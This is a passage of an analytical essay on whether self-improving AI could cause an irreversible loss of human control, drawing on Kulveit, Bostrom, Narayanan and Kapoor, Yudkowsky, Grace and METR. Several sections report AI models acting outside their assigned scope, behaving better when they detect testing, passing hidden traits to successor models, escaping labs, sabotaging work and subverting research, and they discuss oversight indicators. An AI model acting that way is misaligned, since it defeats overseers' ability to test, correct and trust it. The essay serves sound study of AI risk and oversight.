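| South Africa's bombs | Engineers kept it | All six bombs (the uranium stayed in the country, under inspection) | Low, once the military threat had faded |
| CFCs | Chemists kept it | Factories and products, but not the gas already in the air | Moderate, until substitutes were ready |
| Human cloning | Scientists improved it, and cloned monkeys by 2018 | Nothing, as there was no product | Very low |
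| AI that helps build AI | Widely published, apart from companies' recent secrets | Models on a company's own servers, but not published weights | High, as long as rivals continue |

Nobody lost the relevant knowledge in these cases, so permanent knowledge alone does not make a change permanent. Restraint worked in South Africa because one government owned all the bombs, and its reasons for wanting them were disappearing as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left nearby Angola. Inspectors could also compare the uranium they found with the country's production records.

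A small number of manufacturers made most CFCs, and some had substitutes to sell. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Even so, the damage is slow to reverse because the gases last for decades, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

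Cloning is the weakest precedent for AI because it was dangerous, few people wanted it, and no country risked losing a war or a market by refusing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the nuclear precedent doesn't apply well to AI either. Enforcing nuclear limits took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. They write that AI has no equivalent because the core techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months.

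This is somewhat too strong, because the most capable models still need huge numbers of advanced chips in large buildings, which governments can find and count. But if software doubles in efficiency every six months, the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixteenfold in two years and about a thousandfold in five. Controls on chips could therefore slow the most advanced work for some time, but they might not keep any particular ability out of reach for long.

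None of these cases tests loss of control, because bombs, gases and embryos can do harm but don't take over decisions about whether to keep them.

### Slow changes can be permanent, and fast ones reversible

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system plotting against them. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Voters and shoppers influence these systems deliberately, but the need for human work also influences them without anyone intending it. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Workers spend much of what they earn, so businesses have a reason to produce what people want.

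Governments depend on people too. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and it needs human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work, governments could tax AI profits instead of wages and use machines for surveillance and policing. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Governments might still hold elections, but they would risk little by ignoring the results.

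Most of the steps along this path could be reversed if taken alone. A company that had replaced its managers with AI could hire managers again. Competition makes reversal difficult because those who hold back lose out to those who don't. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, this would replace lost wages, but people who once had economic power over the state would now depend on it for money. By the end, the strikes, tax revolts and uprisings that people have used to force governments to change course would no longer work.

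People could remain prosperous while being disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative" disempowerment. In their terms, "absolute" disempowerment means that people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment could meet Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of a permanent loss even while the economy was growing faster than ever.

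Jedlička objects that scenarios like this one include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People who saw their work and influence disappearing would organise and fight back, as they often have before. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door while people decide whether to go through it. That image fits a gradual change better than Pandora's box does, since people would pass through many doors and could turn back at some of them.

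The objection makes the slow route less likely, but it doesn't show that people could still reverse the change late on. Resistance works when companies and governments depend on the people who are resisting. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that dependence shrinks as AI spreads, so resistance has to succeed before the dependence becomes too weak. Jedlička also expects that conflict could make the future less predictable, with sudden shifts as well as reversals.

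Some very fast changes, by contrast, are easy to undo. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the main American share index down by about 9 per cent, with much of the fall coming in a few minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most abnormal trades. The crash was too fast for people to stop, but the exchanges had records of every trade, rules for cancelling them, and the authority to do it. Speed makes a problem harder to catch in time, but whether people can repair it afterwards depends on what they still control.

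### An urn instead of a box

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have become good at inventing technologies, but they have no way to un-invent one.

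As an example of a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, keeping the discovery secret would have worked only for a while, because other physicists would have made it too.

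Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first changed in important ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it themselves. By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

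Unlike Pandora, who opened her box once, people keep drawing inventions from Bostrom's urn, so surviving one dangerous invention doesn't guarantee surviving the next. An invention's effect also depends on the state of the world at the time. Cheap nuclear bombs would stop threatening civilisation if someone invented a good enough defence, or if governments became much better at prevention. Bostrom therefore describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing, although some might never close.

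Self-programming could be a black ball, but it could also make people draw balls faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Suppose that one year of inventions at the normal pace has a 0.1 per cent chance of including a black ball. A hundred years' worth then has a chance of about 10 per cent, whether it takes a century or five years to arrive. But if it arrives in five years, people would have far less time between draws to develop defences and negotiate treaties.

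Bostrom thinks protecting a vulnerable world in general would take much more powerful policing and global government. Those powers might create another permanent danger, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, which Grey and Segerie list as an existential risk.

### The case from indifference

The harm that Price and Tallinn fear comes from indifference. In The Conversation, they describe the pessimists' worry that machines might care about people as little as people care about the bugs on a windscreen. They also mention the complaint that corporations behave like psychopaths unless people rein them in. An artificial intelligence might be similar, but much cleverer and faster.

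Indifference is dangerous because more energy, materials and money would help a machine achieve almost any goal, even making furniture. If the goal doesn't include what people need, it gives the machine no reason to leave enough for them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that controlling resources can help a system in this way, but add that not every capable AI must seek power or resist people who try to stop it. Whether it does depends on its goal and the limits people place on it.

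Price and Tallinn make the same point with their comparison to gorillas, which also has a more hopeful side. The number of mountain gorillas rose from about 620 in 1989 to more than 1,000 by 2018 because people decided to protect them. But the gorillas had no say in that decision. Whether a species in their position does well or badly depends on someone else's priorities.

However, people build AI systems, test them and choose how to train them, whereas gorillas had no part in designing people. The 2012 article also argued that machines had no reason to share human values because they didn't share human evolution. This is less convincing now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains detailed information about what people care about. But a model may represent human values accurately and still not act on them, just as a con artist can understand other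 people's values without respecting them. The argument from indifference is therefore weaker than it was in 2012, but it still applies.

In *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman questions the comparison with apes for another reason. For hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. They became more powerful only in the last few thousand years, as they accumulated tools and knowledge, and apparently not because they were born more intelligent. So a machine with more raw intelligence than people wouldn't automatically be more powerful. But it wouldn't have to start from nothing, as early humans did, because AI systems already learn from what people have written. One system can also copy what it learns to others far faster than people can teach their children.

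Some critics doubt that machines have any real intelligence. Price answers, "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does", and applies the same practical test of who controls the environment better. Price thinks it would be a weak defence to reply that machines never truly "control" anything, since they already drive cars.

### What self-programming adds

A machine could be indifferent to people even if it could not write code. Self-programming increases the danger mainly because a system can pass a flaw to its successors.

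The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 how this could happen with a compiler that translates itself. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a secret way in. He also made it detect when it was translating a compiler and insert both alterations into the new one. He could then delete his changes from the compiler's text. Programmers reading it would find nothing wrong, but every new version would still have the flaw.

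AI models can pass on traits in a similarly hidden way. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to favour owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists began to favour owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. This worked when both models came from the same starting model, and generally failed when they didn't. A company that trains each model on data from the last could pass on a harmful trait without anyone seeing it in the data.

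One defence against Thompson's trick is to translate the suspect compiler with a second, independently built one and compare the results. The equivalent for AI would be to check each new model with tools, people or models that don't come from the same line. Companies don't always do this. Anthropic, for instance, has used one copy of Claude to judge another's work, and two copies may have the same blind spots.

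Small risks also add up over many generations. Suppose each new model has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw, and later checks never remove it. The chance of at least one such flaw is about 18 per cent after ten generations and about 50 per cent after 34. The risk accumulates faster if generations are shorter. It could be much lower if a company kept testing for old flaws with better methods.

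Testing takes skill, which people can lose if they stop doing the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI. Afterwards, when the doctors worked without AI, the rate was about 22 per cent. The two groups of patients may have differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. In AI research, the people who check the work would also face methods they didn't invent. OpenAI warns, in a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

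Current systems already need this oversight. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their assigned scope during testing that year.

Defences may also fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has agreed units, so the gap can't yet be measured and is a way of organising questions. Control may still be adequate as the gap widens, or the gap may already be unsafe even if it stays constant.

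The last danger involves people as much as machines, because a self-amplifying loop would make a small lead more valuable. In the example where r is 1.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, a company six months ahead of its rival starts with software twice as efficient. Ten doublings later, the same six-month lead amounts to about five doublings, which makes the company's software roughly 30 times as efficient as its rival's. A company or government might use such an advantage to make itself impossible to challenge, even if its AI did exactly what it was told. MacAskill and Moorhouse include autocracies that rely on AI among the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

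This calculation assumes that the rival can't copy or steal the leader's improvements. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that rivals can match the best models within months, a decisive lead would be harder to build. But stopping development would also be harder, because competitors would never be far behind.

### Whether power follows from intelligence

The most direct answer to the argument from harm is that intelligence is not the same as power. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They regard electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, because each changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

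Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is almost exactly what Price told people to look at when they argue about intelligence, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but technology has made humans far more powerful. AI is part of that technology, so people who use it become more powerful too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

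Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on making powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by building capable systems without giving them the power to cause a catastrophe. For example, running a nuclear reactor requires some responses faster than any person's, so engineers automate those tasks narrowly and operators keep control of the whole reactor.

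They also expect power to grow slowly, because organisations adopt technology slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. Within hours, the program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because learning through crashes is dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

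If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this reply answers the premise itself, because even a very capable AI would have only the power that people gave it. But people may give it too much. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that don't. Slow adoption would only delay that outcome. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, similarly objects that gradual effects don't prove that AI resembles past technologies.

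AI research is another weakness, because many of the usual delays don't apply to it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, and most of the experiments run on computers. Narayanan has partly moved towards this view. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk published in AI as Normal Technology, he says his framework holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement (RSI) breaks the pattern. In September he wrote that people's remaining role in research is essential for staying in control, and that the balance could fail under "full RSI", a closed loop without people.

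Narayanan still doubts that such a loop would quickly produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, however well designed, can need 10 to 15 years of trials. This is a good reason to expect some kinds of power to arrive slowly, though software faces fewer outside obstacles than medicine. In effect, he puts the critical point at the top of the ladder, where AI builds its successor without people, and defends the normal view below it.

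### Help from AI, large benefits and shared power

AI can speed up safety research as well as the research that makes models more capable. Claude agents have already outperformed two human researchers on one problem in supervising stronger models. If AI helped safety research more than it helped everything else, each generation could be easier to control than the last, and a self-amplifying loop might be good.

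This makes harm less likely, but it doesn't refute the premise, because the safety work has to be ready before the systems that need it. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, discoveries arrive in the same order as before, but people have a tenth of the time for whatever doesn't speed up, such as passing laws or reaching agreements between countries. Safety research also includes questions that are hard to score, and AI's judgement on these has been much less impressive. An AI assistant with a hidden flaw might also do the work badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems.

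Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, calls AI one of the best ways for the human species to advance itself, but also writes that it would be hubris or insanity to think that building it carried no risk. Large benefits show that a permanent change could be very good and that giving up the technology would mean losing more, though they don't show that control will last or that flaws won't spread. Someone can therefore accept every premise of the argument and still think that people should go ahead carefully.

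A final reply is that sharing the technology widely would stop any one company or government from dominating the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise attempts to keep AI in a few hands because the whole system would fail if its single chokepoint did. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society. Independent developers could also check one another's models for inherited flaws.

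This is a strong reply to the fear of a decisive lead, but a weaker one to the other dangers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that checks and balances may not hold if the same incentives push companies, governments and the public to rely more on AI. Sharing also gives dangerous abilities to more people, which is Bostrom's worry about technologies that make destruction easy. Publishing a model's weights prevents a company from keeping the model to itself, but nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

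## How the moment could be missed

If a change is irreversible, people can act only in the time before it happens. The argument's fifth premise is that they might waste that time, but Price's words to the University of Cambridge, "if missed", don't specify how. The crossing might leave no visible sign, or only signs that insiders can see. People might also misread the signs, or understand them and do nothing. These failures need different remedies. For example, publishing more data won't help much if everyone understands the danger but nobody has the authority to stop it.

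### No visible sign

Growth changes smoothly as a loop becomes self-amplifying, so at first it looks like ordinary fast progress. The first nuclear reactor was similar. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite sustained a chain reaction in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It produced about half a watt, and the reaction doubled only about every two minutes. Nobody in the room could have seen or felt whether the reaction was growing or dying out. They knew because Fermi had calculated the point at which it would become self-sustaining and had instruments that counted neutrons.

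AI researchers have no agreed calculation or instrument for identifying the turning point. The bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss in February 2026 might have come from a feedback loop taking hold or from a backlog of human work, which gw calls "the null hypothesis to beat". By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between OpenAI's March model and its later one, enough time for an ordinary large training run of three or four months.

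Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could not be more definite, even though nearly four months had passed and it had seen a great deal of private data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

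The last step of automation may be especially hard to notice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where AI does almost everything, but one human activity, such as setting research direction, still holds back progress. Automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the company's figures.

### Signs that only insiders see

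Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, so the public sees each advance late. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, doubted that any company was hiding a much stronger system. Most thought the best internal models were only one release ahead, because a company's value depends on investors believing it leads the field. "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it," Ege Erdil said. Tom Davidson warned that this could change once AI did most of the companies' research. A company might then gain more by keeping its best models from rivals than by selling them.

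Competition already keeps much of the evidence private. OpenAI's loss curve bent in February 2026, but the public learned of it only in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors where it stands, but he decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return, noting that companies rarely share such data. But when METR assessed Anthropic, it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what the company wanted to hide.

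A nine-month delay would matter far more once a self-amplifying loop had been running for a few years. Insiders may also see too little, because two laboratories can be self-amplifying together when neither would be alone. Each would then need the other's figures to find out.

### Signs that people misread

A test stops being useful when AI systems get nearly everything right. If one model scores 97 per cent and its successor 98, the new model could be slightly better or ten times better. METR's best-known measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, originally relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, models could complete nearly all the tasks in even an expanded set. By December 2026, METR was warning on its home page that the abilities that matter to AI research were "getting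 harder to measure".

METR reports that AI systems typically detect when someone is testing them and behave better when they do. A good result on a safety test may therefore show only how a model behaves under observation.

People's impressions are a poor substitute for tests. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. Each worked on a large, established project that they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took about two hours each. For nearly all of them, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which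 were among the best models of the time.

The programmers had to list their tasks in advance because AI can inflate other measures of output. For instance, it may write longer code that does the same job, or lead people to split one piece of work into several.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| What the programmers expected beforehand | 24 per cent shorter |
| What they believed afterwards | 20 per cent shorter |
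| What economists predicted | 39 per cent shorter |
| What machine-learning experts predicted | 38 per cent shorter |
| What the trial measured | 19 per cent longer |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the programmers afterwards thought it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true effect may have been small, but a gain as large as the programmers believed was very unlikely. Becker and colleagues went through 143 hours of screen recordings, examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five had contributed. They warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of programming or for later AI.

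That result probably didn't hold for long. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The newcomers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR concluded in February 2026 that the true gain was probably larger than these figures.

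The reason was that the people and tasks that AI helped most were dropping out of the trial. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another never completed any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people. And developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

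This kind of trial gets less reliable as AI gets more useful, since fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of them from joining.

In early 2025, programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, but a year later anyone still quoting the 19 per cent slowdown was probably underestimating the benefit. The first mistake leads to false alarms about how far research has sped up, and the second could lead people to dismiss a real acceleration. Companies that rely on staff surveys risk the same errors. In May, METR (2026) objected that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly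 because it was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### Dangers that people understand and ignore

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) uses the *Challenger* disaster as an example of a clear warning that failed. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after cold caused rubber seals called O-rings to fail in one of its booster rockets. Price recounts that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had foreseen the problem six months earlier and warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

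The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Boisjoly and four colleagues concluded that launching was too dangerous and argued against it for hours. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials on the conference call were scornful, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

NASA's managers and engineers also disagreed widely about the shuttle's overall risk. Management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. Engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the chance was about 1 in 100. If management's figure had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 270 years. It flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were about right.

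NASA already had the data and tests it needed before the *Challenger* launch, but the engineers who understood the danger had no power to stop it, and the decision lay with people under pressure to keep to a schedule. AI companies are under similar pressure from their rivals. Price points out two differences that make AI harder. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, so it was fairly clear who the experts were, whereas leading AI scientists disagree with one another. NASA also had people whose job was to decide whether a launch was safe, although they decided badly. In 2023, Price thought no institution had that job for AI.

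People can also ignore a danger because they find it embarrassing to discuss. In 2012 Price feared that AI risk would not be studied seriously because it sounded like science fiction. By 2023 politicians in Washington, London and Brussels were discussing it, but he found that respectable publications still dismissed it. An editorial in the journal *Nature* called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and suggested that it helped technology companies attract investment. Price replies that the journal could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of leading scientists so confidently. The companies may well benefit from such talk, but that doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

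The 2012 worry is partly out of date, because companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. The *Challenger* problem still applies, because more study doesn't give anyone the power to call off a launch.

### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in October 2017 that if AI became dangerous, nothing would happen to make this obvious to everyone, contrary to what many people assume. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 per cent of the time. In five out of eight groups of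 three ordinary students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so people try to seem calm while they watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish.

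Anyone who wants to put off work on AI safety until AGI is close is counting on some event to play the same role. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why none will:

- Even inventors often can't tell that they are close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.
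- A breakthrough arrives when the best-informed people are ready for it. Everyone else knows less than they do, so the goal looks further off to most experts than it really is.
- Researchers judge the distance by how hard their work feels with today's tools. Work at the frontier always feels hard, but Yudkowsky reckoned that one student could do in a week what had been the limit for the whole field about five years earlier.
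- Confident long-range forecasts often have no real model behind them. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered, and hesitantly.
- People can explain away any milestone, sometimes correctly. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer could play chess well without much general intelligence.

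Yudkowsky thinks the evidence that would persuade the doubters will come too late. They say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, when their work stops feeling hard, or when they are very impressed by a machine's intelligence. He argues that AGI would be almost finished by then. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his essay's conclusion that people must either act despite the uncertainty or, in the best case, act too late to help much.

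Yudkowsky also cites a survey of AI researchers, and this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers estimated that it would take 121 years for machines to have an even chance of being able to do all human jobs, but only 44 years when asked about all "tasks". Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that they were guessing. A reader pointed out that those asked about jobs had first given dates for several occupations, and may have made their final date later to stay consistent.

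Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real alarms often fail to do so. In one televised rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even with a fire alarm ringing. Grace thinks alarms mostly work instead by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and, in schools and offices, signalling that someone in authority expects people to leave.

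Grace argues that concern usually builds gradually. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and a few brave people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for the rest. Scientists began to worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering this way, without any single event that convinced everybody. People can therefore choose how strongly to react as the evidence grows, and should correct for their bias towards seeming calm.

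Events since 2017 partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists milestones once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has now reached them, and Yudkowsky was right that there would be no wide agreement that any of them was the signal. But concern has grown greatly without an agreed signal, as Grace's account would predict, and some people have changed their minds because of particular results, such as AI's progress in mathematics.

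The main disagreement is about time. The Montreal treaty came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, and the ozone layer was being damaged slowly enough to allow for that delay. If fully automated research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, concern that built up as gradually would come far too late. Grace admits that the usual process doesn't obviously look up to the challenge.

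Grace's most useful point for the Pandora's box argument is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone must do when it rings. Someone who writes such rules years ahead doesn't look frightened. AI has no natural alarm, but people could make one.

### Whether small accidents would be enough

A serious but survivable accident might prompt action where milestones have not. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* calls this a "warning shot" and gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. One such incident, a security breach in July 2026, led OpenAI to pause training. Outsiders can also learn from these incidents if the company allows it. METR, for instance, has investigated how AI agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

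But people can get used to warning shots. Engineers had found damaged O-ring seals after several shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster. Feynman complained in his part of the inquiry's report that NASA had treated the success of those flights as evidence of safety, even though the damage showed that the seals were not working as designed.

The small accidents people notice may also come from less capable AI models, which are bad at hiding their mistakes or misbehaviour. Developers learn to prevent the failures they catch, but a more capable model might do something similar without anyone noticing. The number of known incidents would then fall while the danger grew.

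Even an unmistakable event may not bring a quick response. Grace notes that the bombing of Hiroshima probably made the whole world take nuclear weapons seriously, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

The greatest limitation of using accidents as warnings is that they are evidence of how AI behaves, not of how fast it is improving. A loop in which AI improves itself can become self-amplifying without causing an accident. People could also lose control gradually, without any accident to learn from, as companies and governments come to rely on AI that works as intended.

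### What people could watch instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes fourteen indicators. Some track how much of AI research is automated or how fast AI is progressing. Others concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much AI's work needs to be checked and how much it is checked.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
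| AI's scores on research tasks | How close AI is to being able to do the work | Real projects are longer and messier than tests |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Staged sabotage by an AI told to attempt it | How often the company's checks catch it | Whether AI would try it without being told to |
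| Tests for deception and cheating | How much supervision a model needs | Models may behave better when they recognise a test |
| Computing power needed for a given score | How fast AI is progressing | Why it is progressing, and whether the top score is rising |
| Staff surveys | Which teams AI helps most | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI has begun to steer research | Staff may play it down, and the decisions may be bad |
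| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI's work | How carefully they check |
| Faults in AI's work | Whether checking keeps up with output | Faults that nobody has found |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Misbehaviour in real work | Attempts that AI managed to hide |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Staff numbers may rise until the last human task is automated |
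| How a company divides its computing power | A shift towards AI that works inside the company | Customer demand also changes the division |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines taking over from labour | Larger training runs or dearer chips have the same effect |
| What AI may do without approval | How much a company trusts AI to act alone | Exceptions, and approvals that people give without looking |

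Most of these indicators measure automation after it has happened. Test scores can give earlier notice, but nobody knows how to convert a score into a date. None of the fourteen directly measures whether the loop is self-amplifying. The figures on computing power come closest, because they show whether software is improving faster, but they don't show whether AI is the cause.

Pretraining loss, which Pachocki wants companies to compare, leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out.

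Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together. If AI took a larger part in major decisions while reviewers found more faults in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. The oversight indicators may be the most useful for Price's purpose, because the point of no return depends on what people can still check and correct, and a company can measure that without determining the value of r.

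All this depends on companies being honest and consistent. They would collect most of the figures themselves, and might define the categories differently or understate automation if they feared that governments would step in. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results, and that companies report the most sensitive ones to governments in confidence. By October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing several such figures. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company had proposed a level at which any of these figures would trigger limits.

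## Attempts to draw the line in advance

Grace suggests that people build their own fire alarm, which means agreeing on a rule while everyone is calm. American stock exchanges adopted such a rule after the 1987 crash. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, the exchanges normally stop all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. They halted trading four times in March 2020 without anyone having to argue first about whether the fall was serious enough.

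A rule like this has five parts:

- An indicator, which for the exchanges is the share index.
- A level, such as 7 per cent.
- A test of whether the indicator has reached the level. The exchanges' computers check this all day.
- A required response, here the 15-minute halt.
- Someone able to enforce it. The exchanges run the trading systems, so they can simply stop them.

All five are harder for AI. A company's rate of progress has to be estimated from months of data, much of it secret, whereas anyone can look up a share index that is at most seconds out of date. Too low a threshold leads to false alarms, and too high a threshold leads to missed warnings. The rule can also change how people behave as they approach the threshold. When China introduced trading halts in January 2016, many investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and the regulator dropped the rule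 after four days. An AI company near a limit might similarly hurry to finish a model, or find reasons to measure its progress differently.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI research automation. Anthropic's are in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025.

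| Threshold | Ability that counts | Speed that counts | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at competitive cost | "We observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Improve security, monitoring and testing, and report on them |
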